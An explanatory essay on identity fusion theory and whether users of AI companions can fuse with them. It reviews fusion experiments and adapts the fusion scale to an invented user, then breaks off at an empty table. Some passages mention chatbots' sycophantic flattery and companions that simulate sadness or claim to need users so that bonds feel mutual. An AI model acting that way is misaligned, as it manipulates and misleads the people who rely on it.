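# Identity fusion with AI companions and what it predicts about user behavior

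## What is identity fusion, and how does it differ from attachment?

Identity fusion is a felt union between a person and something else, most often a group. Someone who is fused with a country keeps a clear sense of being an individual, but feels one with the country and feels that each makes the other stronger. Social psychologists study fusion mainly because it predicts sacrifice, such as giving up money, relationships, safety or life for the group. They call the group the fusion target, and in recent years they have also applied the term to leaders, values, brands and individual people. Many people now talk regularly with chatbots that they describe as friends, partners or relatives, so chatbots might also be fusion targets. Whether the concept applies to them depends on exactly what fusion is and how it differs from the better-known bonds, especially attachment, that researchers already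 report in these users.

### What group identification left unexplained

The idea of identity fusion dates from 2005, when William Swann of the University of Texas at Austin and Ángel Gómez of Spain's National University of Distance Education (UNED) began discussing terrorism. Swann was thinking of the 2001 attack on the Twin Towers, and Gómez of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Swann, Klein and Gómez recall in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)* that the pair first searched the older literature. Sociologists and anthropologists since Émile Durkheim had described the emotions of intense togetherness, but had not explained what happens to a person's identity. Social psychologists had a theory of identity, but they had built it for another purpose.

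Social identity theory was meant to explain prejudice and discrimination between groups. Its central idea is group identification, which means seeing oneself as a member of a group and drawing some self-regard from the group's standing. In the classic versions, people who identify with a group undergo "depersonalization": they come to see themselves as typical members, interchangeable with the rest. The social self (Spaniard, Democrat) also competes with the personal self (shy, stubborn, careful), so when one becomes more prominent, the other becomes less so.

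Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2009) objected in *Identity Fusion* that this describes a follower. Someone who feels interchangeable with everyone else may fall in line and obey a leader. But an extraordinary act is by definition something the typical member does not do, so the initiative for it has to come from something other than conformity. They also doubted the measures. One widely used identification scale asks whether respondents would feel embarrassed if a media story criticised their group. A Canadian who recognises many features shared with other Canadians could score high on such a scale without having any emotional connection to Canada.

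Another explanation was that terrorists have a weak or uncertain sense of self. Swann and Gómez found no systematic research to support this and proposed the reverse, that firmly held identities can drive extreme acts. They also questioned depersonalization, an assumption they thought still guided most of the field, though they acknowledged that several social identity researchers had questioned it before them.

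### Oneness and reciprocal strength

In the revised theory of Swann and colleagues, fusion has two parts. Oneness is the feeling that self and target are one. Strongly fused people still acknowledge a clear boundary between themselves and others, but they experience it as porous. Reciprocal strength is the feeling that the target makes me strong and that I make it strong, so a supporter who merely basks in a club's success has only half of it. The standard measure, a seven-item questionnaire called the verbal fusion scale, has items for both parts.

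The porous boundary leads to what fusion theorists call identity synergy. The personal self stays active and its energy goes into acts for the target, so whatever stirs someone as an individual can also stir that person on the group's behalf. The theorists compare a fused person's defence of the group to defending an arm or a leg, which nobody finds puzzling. Some of their evidence comes from studies in which high-school students rode an exercise bike, ran sprints or played dodgeball. The exertion made strongly fused students do more for the group, for instance by giving their own money to a needy member or by racing an avatar that represented the group.

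Definitions of identity fusion vary somewhat between authors. Newson, Cunliffe and Whitehouse (2025), in *Fusing concept to theory*, describe it as the "total overlap" of personal and social identities, but also list an active personal self among its defining principles. Reese and Whitehouse (2020), in *The Development of Identity Fusion*, describe an expanded personal identity, which the group strengthens and emboldens. In both accounts, the personal self survives rather than vanishing into the group, which distinguishes fusion from some of the conditions that look most like it in chatbot users.

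### An experiment with unwanted praise

The 2009 experiments rest on self-verification, the experience of being seen by others as one sees oneself. People want this even when the view is unflattering. A man who considers himself shy will tend to look for ways to reassert that he is if someone tells him he isn't. Swann and his co-authors reasoned that if a fused person's individual and group identities are joined, challenging the individual identity should lead the person to defend the group identity.

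For the first experiment, the researchers recruited students at UNED, 602 of whom completed both stages. The students listed five of their own negative traits (shy, insecure and stubborn were the most common) and wrote a paragraph about how they behaved. They also chose from five pictures in which two circles, representing the self and Spain, overlapped to different degrees. The researchers counted the 237 who chose complete overlap as fused. Four to five months later, they told each student that another participant had read the paragraph and guessed the writer's traits. In one condition, the stranger had supposedly got four of the five right. In the other, the stranger had supposedly got only one right and had seen the student more favorably than the student did on the other four. Everyone then rated statements such as "I would fight someone physically threatening another Spaniard".

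Unearned praise made the fused students more willing to fight for Spain (standardised coefficient 0.16, p = .003) but had no significant effect on the others (−0.02, p = .65). A second experiment, with 326 students, attributed the feedback to someone from another European country, to test whether the fused students were only reacting to disagreement from a fellow Spaniard. The results were similar, with coefficients of 0.29 for the fused students and −0.01 for the others.

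In a third experiment, Swann and colleagues gave only flattering feedback to 421 high-school pupils, then asked some what they would do to defend themselves and others what they would do to defend Spain. Either question made fused pupils more willing to die for Spain, but only the question about Spain had this effect on pupils who were not fused. This is hard to reconcile with the older view that group loyalty displaces the personal self, because a reminder of the personal self should then have weakened the loyalty or left it unchanged.

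The effects are smaller than the language of fighting and dying suggests. On a scale from −3 to 3, fused students in the first experiment averaged −1.96 for willingness to fight, against −2.38 for the others, so both groups were on average unwilling to fight. These were also questionnaire answers, and 520 of the 602 respondents were women. Group identification also predicted willingness to fight in the same analysis. The circles measured only overlap, or oneness. In their later chapter, Swann, Klein and Gómez concede that the picture did not distinguish fusion well from identification, so researchers wrote a verbal scale that includes reciprocal strength. They report that later studies with two different fusion measures replicated the effect of challenging personal self-views.

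### AI companions and how users describe them

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT can also fill the role. Early chatbots could answer users only within narrow limits. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on such systems, current companions can combine responsiveness with a lasting persona and a long shared history.

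The best figures on what users call the relationship come from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters or create their own. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described in their own words the chatbot they used most. Friendship or family ties appeared in 45.8% of the descriptions and romance in 11.8%. Among those who gave another main reason, 46.8% still used companionship terms.

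A smaller group of 237 participants also donated their chats, which covered 4,664 sessions. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. Role-play makes these numbers harder to interpret because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a user who writes love scenes with a character may be enjoying a story rather than keeping up a relationship. They measured companionship use, the intensity of interaction and self-disclosure, and related all three to well-being. People whose main use was companionship reported lower well-being, though a survey at one point in time cannot show which came first. Zhang and colleagues did not measure fusion. The word "friend" in a user's written response identifies the kind of relationship but gives very little evidence of whether the user feels the friend has become part of the self.

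### One user, several possible bonds

Suppose Ruth, a nurse who lives alone, talks every evening with a companion she has named Otto. She looks forward to their talks during the day, turns to Otto after a bad shift, and is upset when the app goes down. She is steadier when she goes to work because they have talked.

Attachment is a bond in which someone seeks closeness, comfort and security from another and is distressed by separation. Harvard's D3 Institute summarises researcher Julian De Freitas's argument that users of AI companions show all four of its usual markers: staying close, distress at loss, seeking comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from the bond to function independently. Part of the evidence is a study of only 14 Replika users. The distress can be severe. When the app Soulmate closed in 2023, a user named Mike lost Anne, the companion he had created on it, and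 told a researcher that it felt like losing the love of his life, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. A person can feel all of this without identity fusion, the feeling that the companion is part of who they are and that they make it strong.

Researchers disagree about how much attachment and fusion overlap. Reese and Whitehouse distinguish the two and trace the earliest fusion to the recognition of biological kin. As Swann and colleagues describe this account, an adopted child who rarely saw its biological mother would be attached to the adoptive mother and fused with the biological one. Swann and colleagues are sceptical. They see considerable overlap, including an intense feeling of oneness in both, but argue that only fusion requires a personal self. An infant can be attached to a caregiver before it understands that it is a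 distinct individual, at about 18 months, but it cannot fuse until then because it has no personal self.

The kind of target doesn't distinguish fusion from attachment either. John Bowlby, the founder of attachment theory, held that groups and institutions can also be attachment figures, and *The Association Between Adult Attachment Patterns, Attachment to Group and Mental Health* takes up this point. Klein, in *The fusion-secure base hypothesis*, goes further and argues that a group people are fused with can itself provide the security that attachment theorists describe. Ruth might therefore be both attached to Otto and fused with it, or only attached, and we could not tell which from a high score on an attachment scale.

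Group identification is easier to distinguish from fusion. Ruth might belong to an online community of companion users and feel proud when it gets favorable newspaper coverage. Her bond is with the group and depends partly on the group's standing. Swann and his co-authors describe research on the 2008 elections in the United States and Spain that shows the difference. Voters fused with their party took both victory and defeat personally, while those who identified with it enjoyed victory but distanced themselves from defeat.

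Ruth's relationship with Otto also resembles the one-sided bond that a viewer may form with a television presenter who has never heard of her, except that Otto answers. Users disagree about whether the bond is one-sided in a deeper sense. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use companions and assistants, some participants were reluctant to grant a chatbot humanlike status because they saw the relationship as serving them and not the AI. Withholding that status also let them keep an "off button" and owe the chatbot nothing in return. If Ruth thinks this way, she could hardly agree that she makes Otto strong.

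Other users might feel that they strengthen their AI companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* notes that simulated sadness, or a claim to need the user, can make attachment feel mutual. Reciprocal strength is a feeling, so Ruth could have it whether or not there is anything in Otto for her to strengthen. Users seem to feel more easily that the AI strengthens them. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) had become more confident since opening up to an AI, and another found that the conversations sharpened their views about identity and ethics. These interviews concerned the affirmation of identity, which is at most the AI-to-user half of reciprocal strength.

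Dependence can sound much like fusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how using language models can disempower people, includes the example of a user who describes "losing track of where I end and you begin" and can no longer find their own voice. If Ruth had written that, she might well choose the picture in which the circles overlap completely, but she would lack the personal self that is supposed to drive fusion. A measure of overlap alone could put her in the same category as someone whom the relationship had made more sure of herself.

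Addiction means losing control over use. Neuroscience News, reporting on research from the University of British Columbia, lists anxiety when offline, chest pain, and chatbot sessions that replace sleep and relationships. *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the evidence came from online forums, so it cannot show how common these symptoms are among all users. Ruth could have every symptom and feel no union with Otto. She could also be fused with Otto and talk to it for ten minutes a day, because the definition of fusion does not require heavy use.

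If Ruth were fused with Otto, she would feel that Otto was part of her and that they made each other stronger, but she would still feel like herself. The 2009 experiments suggest how fusion might differ from attachment in practice. Suppose a colleague kindly but wrongly tells Ruth that she isn't shy. She might go home and talk it over with Otto if she were only attached to it, but if she were fused, we would expect her also to become more willing to stand up for Otto, even though the colleague never mentioned Otto.

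## Can a person fuse with an AI system?

By definition, a person can probably fuse with an AI system. Nearly all early fusion studies asked people about their country, but Swann and his co-authors suggested in 2012 that people might also fuse with God, a calling or a brand. Their revised theory extends the idea to "any entity that has distinctive and readily identifiable qualities". It treats family-like ties to other people as helpful but not required, since someone can fuse with liberty, which has no members. Ruth's companion Otto would easily qualify, because it has a name, a manner of speaking and a history with her. But this definition excludes very little, so studies that measured fusion with targets other than groups are a better guide.

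### Twins, laptops and a lion

The studies closest to Ruth's situation concern a bond with one other individual. In *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism*, Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues (2017) asked Spanish twins to rate their agreement with three statements, such as "I am one with my twin", from 0 to 10. In the first study, of 190 twins, identical twins averaged 7.97 and fraternal twins 7.01. The more fused twins also wanted more contact with each other and more shared experiences. In two further studies, of 482 and 226 twins, identical twins were more willing to forgive a twin who had let them down and to make sacrifices for the twin, and their stronger fusion helped to explain the difference statistically. The studies relied on questionnaires and did not manipulate fusion, so they could not show that it caused this willingness. Swann and colleagues, citing studies from 2017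 and 2018, also list romantic partners among the individuals people fuse with.

Brands are further from Ruth's case because they don't talk back, but closer because a company sells them. *The Nature and Effects of Consumer Identity Fusion in Consumer-Brand Relationships* (Lin, 2012) reworded the verbal fusion scale for Apple, with items such as "This brand is me". After completing it, 190 students read an invented news story about a faulty MacBook screen, with either 50 or 5,000 reported cases. When the fault was minor, the more fused students were less inclined to abandon Apple. When it was severe, fusion had no detectable effect, although this difference between the conditions was only marginally significant. *Nothing can tear us apart* (Lin and Sung, 2014) reported that brand fusion predicted loyalty after a company's misconduct or failure better than brand identification did.

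Swann and colleagues describe six studies of fusion with values among people on either side of the debates over guns and abortion. They compared fusion with the cause against a standard measure of "sacred values", which are values people would refuse to trade away at any price. Fusion consistently better predicted how willing people said they were to fight and die for the cause.

In 2015 a trophy hunter killed Cecil, a lion in Zimbabwe, and thousands of people sent money to WildCRU, the Oxford research unit that had been studying him. Buhrmester, Burnham and colleagues (2018), in *How Moments Become Movements*, surveyed donors twice and analysed the answers of the 160 who responded both times. As in the 2009 experiments, donors chose from five pictures of overlapping circles, here to show how much they felt at one with Cecil and with WildCRU. In the first survey the average was 3.59 out of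 5 for Cecil and 3.05 for WildCRU. The pictures measure only oneness, so we don't know whether anyone felt that Cecil made them strong. Still, the donors, most of whom lived in the United States, reported considerable oneness with a dead animal that had never known they existed.

An AI companion would be an odd addition to this list because it answers, as a twin or a partner does, but is also a product that the firm selling it can change. Swann and colleagues suggest that fusion with brands and animals may be fusion with the values they symbolise. That explanation works for Cecil, who came to stand for conservation, but less well for Otto, who is a particular conversation partner to Ruth and doesn't obviously stand for anything.

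### Clarity, consistency and congruence

Swann and colleagues propose three properties that should make a target attractive to fuse with, though they acknowledge that the subject still needs research. One is clarity, which means that the target is well defined and easy to identify. They would expect stronger fusion with patriotism than with happiness, which is vague, and they think direct contact helps because it gives people richer and more concrete information. A companion app has this clarity. Otto has one name and one voice, and Ruth deals with it directly every evening. A general assistant used mainly for spreadsheets and occasionally for comfort has a less definite character, so we might expect less fusion with it.

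Consistency is the degree to which a target keeps providing what first attracted the person. Swann and colleagues give the example of imprisoned jihadists who had joined for the movement's professed values and left after seeing how its members behaved. Friendship groups depend instead on members who reliably support one another. Few friends could be as available as a chatbot. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) recruited 20 users of AI companions on Reddit and interviewed them about what they got from the relationship. One said therapists were absent in moments of crisis, whereas "ChatGPT was there always".

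A companion's character is less secure than its availability because a developer can alter it overnight. Users are vulnerable to significant harm when a companion's perceived identity changes, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Whether an update breaks consistency should depend on what the user wanted from the companion. A slightly different Otto may be enough for Ruth if she wanted someone to talk to after a shift, but may not be if she wanted Otto's particular dry humour.

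The remaining property, congruence, is a fit between the target and other parts of the self. Someone already fused with a god can more easily fuse with the god's followers, and Swann and colleagues describe "fusion clusters" in which several related targets strengthen one another. Most targets are congruent with only some people, but a chatbot can adapt to whoever is using it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of how Character.AI users discuss their chats in public, lists "bot identity alignment" as one of four ways users build identities together with a character. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees found an AI "a more accurate mirror" than a therapist. Neither study measured fusion.

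Too much mirroring could undermine clarity, though. If Otto adopts every opinion Ruth expresses, it has fewer qualities of its own, so she has a less distinct target to feel one with. At the extreme, Ruth might no longer be able to tell her own thoughts from Otto's suggestions.

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, places that extreme at the end of what it calls a proximity framework. The framework describes how far an AI's contributions have entered a person's self-understanding, and it has four levels:

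- Separated: the AI is a bounded tool, such as a grammar checker.
- Coordinated: the person works with the AI but knows who contributed what.
- Integrated: the AI's output shapes how people present or remember themselves, as when a teenager adopts a college essay that an AI wrote.
- Merged: the boundary between personal thought and AI suggestion collapses. The examples are AI "clones" that act in someone's place and reports of "AI psychosis".

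This is a theoretical proposal, not a measured result. It borrows its overlapping circles from Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS), a measure of closeness between people. At the merged level, as in dependence, the circles overlap but the person no longer has an active personal self, so this level should not be mistaken for strong fusion. The review mentions a study in which people experienced letters from a simulated future self as representations of themselves, but often saw agents they could chat with as friends or counsellors. Conversation may help people keep seeing the AI as distinct from themselves, which fusion requires.

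### What makes people fuse

Swann and colleagues now treat self-verification as central to fusion. They describe eight studies by Gómez and others. In some, people were more fused with a group, a leader or even a value when they felt it confirmed their view of themselves. In two experiments, increasing people's sense that their group verified them also increased their fusion with the group. In interviews, imprisoned gang members who felt that the gang knew and understood them were more fused with it. Confirming a negative self-view appears to increase fusion as much as confirming a positive one.

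A chatbot with a good memory seems well suited to providing self-verification. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees said of their companion, "It's someone who really understands you." Another, whose late father had been the only person who really understood them, felt that the AI "just gets me". These remarks describe feeling understood, which is close to self-verification, but they don't show whether fusion followed.

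Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, which means they agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Sycophancy can contradict a user's self-view or verify it, depending on the form it takes. If Ruth thinks of herself as shy and Otto tells her she is a born performer, she gets the same kind of unwanted praise as the students in the 2009 experiments. If she calls herself difficult and Otto agrees, Otto verifies her self-view, even if that is bad for her. Experiments on chatbots' wording would need to separate these two cases.

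Another proposed cause of fusion is a perceived shared essence. Swann and colleagues describe experiments in which prompting people to think about the genes or values they shared with fellow group members strengthened family-like ties among those who were already strongly fused. A chatbot shares no genes with Ruth, but it can profess her values as readily as a friend can. Users may also feel that part of the companion comes from them. The interviewee who felt well understood said, "It's built on what I taught it."

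*Human-AI attachment*, a review of attachment research by Shu, Lai and He (2026), cites earlier work in which people who had helped to create a robot came to see it as an extension of themselves. It adds that as such agents become more human-like, people may instead see them as having a separate identity. Fusion would require a companion that the user recognises as partly their own work but still experiences as someone else.

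The third cause is intense shared experience. Remembering the 2011 Christchurch earthquake increased people's fusion with their local community, and even moving in time with others produced more fusion than moving out of time. Eom and Renner's interviewees had been through intense moments with their companions. One turned to an AI in the middle of the night, unsure whether an asthma attack or an anxiety attack was starting. Another's chatbot had stored exchanges with someone who later died, and sometimes mentioned that person. The user found this comforting: "I am not the only one carrying the memory forward."

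Only the user lived through these events, so whether a chatbot can supply this cause depends on whether the user feels that it was there too. The study of Cecil's donors gives some reason to think that this feeling matters. People who reflected deeply on the lion's death tended to become more fused with WildCRU, but only if they considered the death central both to themselves and to their fellow conservationists. Fusion that arises this way may also fade, as the title of *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* indicates.

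### Does fusion require shared blood or shared suffering?

The Oxford anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse puts much more weight on kinship and ordeals than Swann does. In his evolutionary account, fusion helped bands of warriors hold together. Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse (2025), in *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, distinguish at least two routes to fusion. People may perceive shared ancestry, partly through physical resemblance, or they may go through a transformative ordeal together, such as combat, a humiliating defeat or a hazing. The ordeal leaves vivid memories, and as people reflect on them, they come to see the event as part of who they and their companions are.

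Swann and colleagues accept that shared suffering can bond people but deny that it has priority over other causes. They point out that combat can also isolate people and leave them with post-traumatic stress, and that a long-term study of university hazing found bonding after positive experiences but not after negative ones. Teenagers also fuse with their friends without any obvious ordeal. Whitehouse and his colleagues have replied that modern events such as raves may serve the same purpose as the old rituals, but Swann and colleagues object that raves are enjoyable. They suspect that many strong bonds grow gradually as people live alongside each other for months or years, and that some of the bonding Whitehouse attributes to hardship comes from self-verification, because people under pressure get to know each other well.

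They also criticise Whitehouse for considering only groups. That seems too strong, since he co-authored the study that measured fusion with Cecil. The twin study, which he and Swann both co-authored, doesn't settle the argument either. In its first sample, same-sex fraternal twins averaged 7.76, almost as high as the average for identical twins, while opposite-sex fraternal twins averaged only 6.19. Fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, whether or not they are the same sex, so genes alone cannot explain that gap. Whitehouse could point out that same-sex twins look more alike, and Swann could answer that they have probably shared more experiences.

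Neither side applies its theory to chatbots in these works, so the implications for AI are inferences. If Swann is right, fusion with a companion could develop without dramatic experiences. It could happen to someone like the interviewee who has coffee with the companion each morning, checks in around lunch and spends the evening with it, as long as the companion stays much the same and the user feels that it sees them accurately.

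If Whitehouse is right, fusion with an AI should be uncommon, because Otto is not Ruth's relative and cannot suffer with her. But a chatbot that imitates a dead parent could evoke a sense of kinship, and some users may believe that a companion went through a crisis with them. On Whitehouse's account, users who lost their companions in the same update could also fuse with one another, because they went through an ordeal together.

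Researchers could help decide between the two accounts by comparing fusion in people who have had a calm, long-standing relationship with a companion and people who have known theirs for less time but came through a crisis with it. High scores in the calm group would suggest that fusion does not require shared suffering.

### Can a user make an AI strong?

Reciprocal strength is a harder condition to meet than oneness. Shu and colleagues define human-AI attachment as non-reciprocal, since the AI gives support at almost any hour and the user has to do very little to earn it. Like the users who felt they owed their chatbot nothing, such a user has little reason to feel that they make the AI strong.

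Vázquez and colleagues also contrast fusion with self-expansion, the theory that people grow by taking on a partner's resources and perspectives. They compare self-expansion to a hostile takeover, in which the buyer acquires what the other company owned. A fused person instead shares with the other and feels compelled to strengthen it. Much of what users describe sounds more like self-expansion, and the Inclusion of AI in Self scale (IAIS), the subject of *Beyond Overlap*, is based on that theory rather than on fusion. The interviewee who had taught an AI so much about themselves also used a separate therapy chat every day for six months. They deleted it after realising "I can do it on my own", having taken what they needed and feeling no duty to the chat.

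The Apple study suggests that reciprocal strength is generally a weaker part of fusion with commercial targets. Lin measured how closely answers to each item followed the factor the fusion items shared, with 1 being a perfect match. Four items about union or an emotional bond scored between 0.80 and 0.87, while "I make this brand strong" scored 0.50 and "I am strong because of this brand" scored 0.45. Students who felt one with Apple less reliably felt that they made Apple strong or that Apple made them strong. This is understandable, since each student is one of many millions of customers.

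Ruth's position with Otto is different. Nobody else has talked to this Otto, corrected it or given it its memories, so she could reasonably believe that it is a richer character because of her. She might also feel that she keeps it going by paying the subscription, or that she protects it by defending it to sceptical friends. People who work for liberty can likewise believe that they strengthen it, although liberty feels nothing. Reciprocal strength therefore seems possible with a companion that the user has shaped, and harder to imagine with a general assistant that treats everyone much the same way. Measures of attachment or closeness can't show how common reciprocal strength is, because they don't cover what the user gives.

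### The persona, the model, the company or the other users

Ruth's fusion with Otto could have at least four targets: the persona with the name and the memories, the language model that produces its replies, the company that runs the service, or the community of people who use it. Her behavior would depend heavily on which of these she is fused with.

Suppose the company replaces the underlying model and Otto begins to sound different. If Ruth is fused with the persona, we would expect her to try to get the old Otto back, perhaps by moving her saved conversations to a rival service. If she is fused with the model, we would expect her to object to its retirement even if Otto keeps the same name and memories, and she might be content with the same model in another app under another name. Probably few users think of the model as separate from the persona, but those who choose a particular version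 of a general assistant may.

Fusion with the company would predict the opposite response. In a brand fusion study summarised by Boston University (2020), fused customers were more willing to forgive a company's environmental misconduct and intended to buy more of its products. A user fused with Otto's maker might excuse the change and keep paying. If Ruth were fused with the community of users, her loyalty would be to people, and the existing research would apply most directly, since most of it concerns groups. She might join a protest for the sake of other users even if her own Otto were unaffected.

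A person can be fused with several of these at once, and the Cecil study shows how one bond may lead to another. Donors more distressed by the lion's death were more fused with Cecil, and those more fused with Cecil were more fused with WildCRU. Over the following months, average fusion with WildCRU rose slightly, from 3.05 to 3.26, while fusion with Cecil did not change. Buhrmester and colleagues report that fusion with WildCRU predicted later donations, with each additional point on the five-point scale multiplying the odds of giving again by about 1.5. Swann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that fusion with Cecil predicted later donations, but that is not the predictor the study reports.

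By analogy, affection for Otto could grow into loyalty to the company that provides it. But WildCRU had no part in killing Cecil, whereas a company that changes or deletes a companion is responsible for the loss. A user fused with the persona may therefore turn against the company, much as supporters fused with a political leader may turn against the party that removes that leader.

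## Do the scales for identity fusion work when the target is an AI?

To predict what Ruth would do if the company changed Otto, researchers would first have to measure whether she is fused and with what. They have three established measures of identity fusion, all developed for groups such as countries. The standard one, the verbal fusion scale, could probably work for an AI companion with some changes. Most of its seven items still make sense with a chatbot's name in them, but one assumes a group with other members, and people who are attached or dependent but not fused might agree with several. Nobody appears to have published a study that used the scale with an AI companion as the target. Studies of AI users have instead measured closeness, attachment, dependence, or how far AI has become part of the user's self-concept.

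### Three ways to measure fusion

In the pictorial item, people choose one of the five pairs of circles from the 2009 experiments. Newson and colleagues describe it as a development of the IOS, the older measure of closeness, with a last picture added for total inclusion. At first, researchers counted people as fused only if they chose that picture, but many now treat fusion as a matter of degree. *Basque Ethnic Identity and Collective Empowerment* used both approaches, scoring the pictures from 1 to 5 and also comparing people who chose the fifth with everyone else.

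The pictures differ between studies. *Exploring the Pathways Between Transformative Group Experiences and Identity Fusion* used seven pictures to measure fusion with "All Muslims". In *Anti-social behavior and soccer identities*, the picture that counted as fused showed a small circle for the fan completely inside a large circle for the club. A chatbot user might choose that picture because the relationship makes them feel protected, or because they feel they have lost their sense of self in it, which is closer to dependence than to fusion.

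*The Dynamic Identity Fusion* (2016) introduced the Dynamic Identity Fusion Index (DIFI), which puts the circles on a screen. In the npm package *identityfusion*, a ready-made version for web surveys, respondents drag a circle labelled "Me" over the group's circle or move it with buttons. The program records the distance between the circles and how much they overlap. This is a finer measure than five pictures, but it still captures only how close to the target or joined with it someone feels.

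The verbal fusion scale consists of seven statements, such as "I am one with my country". Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7 (originally from 0 to 6), and researchers average the ratings. One statement says that the country makes the respondent strong, and another says that the respondent makes the country strong. Swann and colleagues report a consensus that this scale is the best measure of fusion unless practical obstacles rule it out. Newson and colleagues recommend the pictures for people who read little, for languages that lack a translation, and for studies that ask about several groups at once.

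### How the verbal scale performs with groups

*On the Nature of Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) introduced the scale and tested it in ten studies. One aim was to show discriminant validity, meaning that the scale measures something different from related scales, most obviously those for group identification. A factor analysis, which groups questions by how similarly people answer them, put the fusion items and the identification items in separate clusters, based on answers from 1,000 respondents.

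Swann and colleagues report that the fusion scale correlated .23, .26 and .56 with three identification measures, in samples of roughly 110 to 250 people. Two scales share about 5% of their variance at a correlation of .23 and about 31% at .56, so how distinct fusion looks depends a good deal on which identification measure researchers compare it with.

The verbal scale also predicted support for extreme acts on the group's behalf better than the pictorial item did, and the pictorial item did better than a measure of identification. When the researchers analyzed both fusion measures together, only the verbal one was still predictive. Swann and colleagues write that the difference is presumably due to reciprocal strength, and they note that a 2023 meta-analysis may be an exception to this ranking.

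People who scored high for one group did not tend to score high for others. Fusion with one's religion, for instance, was almost unrelated to fusion with one's country (all correlations were below .11). This suggests that high scorers do not just agree with any warmly worded statement.

Researchers disagree about whether the scale measures one thing or two. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale* cites Latin American samples in which the items split into connectedness and reciprocal strength. *Indicators of Identity and Psychological Well-Being in Immigrant Population* modelled the two parts separately, with three items each, for both Colombia and Chile. But in *Collective Efficacy in Sports and Physical Activities*, a single factor accounted for 68% of the variation in the answers.

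The disagreement may not matter much for countries if people who feel one with their country usually also feel that they and the country strengthen each other. It matters more for products. In the Apple study, the strength items correlated only weakly with the rest of the scale, and the correlation could be even weaker for a chatbot.

Published versions of the scale also differ in more than the name of the target. *The "Bright Side" of Identity Fusion* used a seven-item scale with a statement about feeling "fused with" one's region, a phrase the standard items don't contain. The items were highly consistent (alpha of .92, where 1 is the maximum), but this shows only that each person tended to answer them similarly. Seven differently worded statements about loving a chatbot could score as high without measuring fusion.

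### The seven items with Otto as the target

Wright, An and Ahn (2025) print all seven items in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*. The table below rewords each one for Ruth. The verdicts are based on reading the items, since there are no answers from AI users to analyse.

| Item reworded for Otto | Does it carry over? | What else agreement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Otto is me. | Partly | Otto resembles me, or I can't tell us apart |
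| I am one with Otto. | Yes | Our characters are one in the story we are writing |
| I feel immersed in Otto. | Poorly | I get absorbed in our conversations |
| I have a deep emotional bond with Otto. | Yes | I am attached to Otto |
| I am strong because of Otto. | Yes | I couldn't cope without Otto |
| I'd do more for Otto than the other members would. | No | Unclear, because there are no other members |
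| I make Otto strong. | Partly | I train it, pay for it or rate it highly |

"I am one with Otto" has the best precedent, because the twin researchers used nearly the same sentence for a bond with one other individual. "Otto is me" is odder, because people seem able to read "My country is me" figuratively, but a user might take "Otto is me" as a factual claim and reject it. The users in *Digital Companionship* who didn't see a chatbot as humanlike might feel strongly united with it and still disagree with any sentence that seems to treat it as a person.

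The item about an emotional bond has the opposite problem, since almost anyone who loves a companion would agree with it. Ruth would give it a 7 even if she were attached to Otto but not fused. The item has the same weakness when the target is a partner or a sibling, and researchers can handle it by also giving an attachment scale and checking whether the item correlates more strongly with fusion or with attachment.

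Feeling immersed in a chatbot probably means losing track of time while talking to it, as one might with a novel or a game, rather than feeling part of something larger, as one might with a country. A Character.AI user who enjoys long adventures with a fictional pirate could truthfully give the immersion item the highest rating. The item would then measure engagement rather than fusion, so researchers should drop it or test a replacement such as "[chatbot's name] is part of who I am".

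Some users already describe something like the fifth item. A participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* said that creative work with an AI companion had helped build "self-sufficient confidence". The participant who had become more confident since opening up to an AI couldn't say how much of that came from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". Both would presumably agree that they are strong because of the AI. Someone who feels helpless without it might agree too, so an extra item such as "I would still be strong if Otto were gone" could help identify that person.

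The sixth item cannot survive as it is. In its original form, people compare what they would do for their group with what other members would do. Ruth is the only person who knows Otto, so she has nobody to compare herself with. Each obvious repair changes the question:

- "More than anyone else would do for Otto" is true of almost every user, since nobody else has met their companion.
- "More than other users would do for their companions" requires Ruth to guess about strangers and their chatbots.
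- "More for Otto than for my friends" ranks Otto against other targets, which the original item doesn't do.

The item works better when many people share the target. Someone devoted to one version of a general assistant could sensibly claim to do more for it than its other users would. For a private persona like Otto, leaving the item out would be safer. There is precedent for using fewer items, since the study of fusion with Colombia and Chile used six, and Wright and colleagues used only four to collect their data on American national identity.

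Researchers most need the item "I make Otto strong" because it covers the half of reciprocal strength that attachment scales miss, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A country can be strong in war, in sport or in its economy. A chatbot might be strong because it remembers more, has more subscribers or gives better answers. Ruth might agree with the item because she has shaped Otto's character over two years. Another user might agree because they believe their chats help to train the company's next model, which needn't involve any bond with Otto. Adding "I help Otto become more fully itself" might get closer to the intended meaning, but only interviews could show whether users understand it that way.

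The name in the blank also matters, because if the items referred to "my Replika", some people would think of the character and others of the app. A survey could use the name each person has given the companion, then repeat the items for the company and for the community of users. It should also leave out phrases such as "right now", because fusion researchers distinguish passing feelings of fusion from stable fusion, which they assess without mentioning time.

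### Two users who choose the same circles

Karim, another invented user, has a companion called Juno. He and Ruth both choose the picture of complete overlap, and on the DIFI they drag one circle fully over the other. They then answer the verbal scale without the item about other group members.

| | Ruth, about Otto | Karim, about Juno |
|---|---|---|
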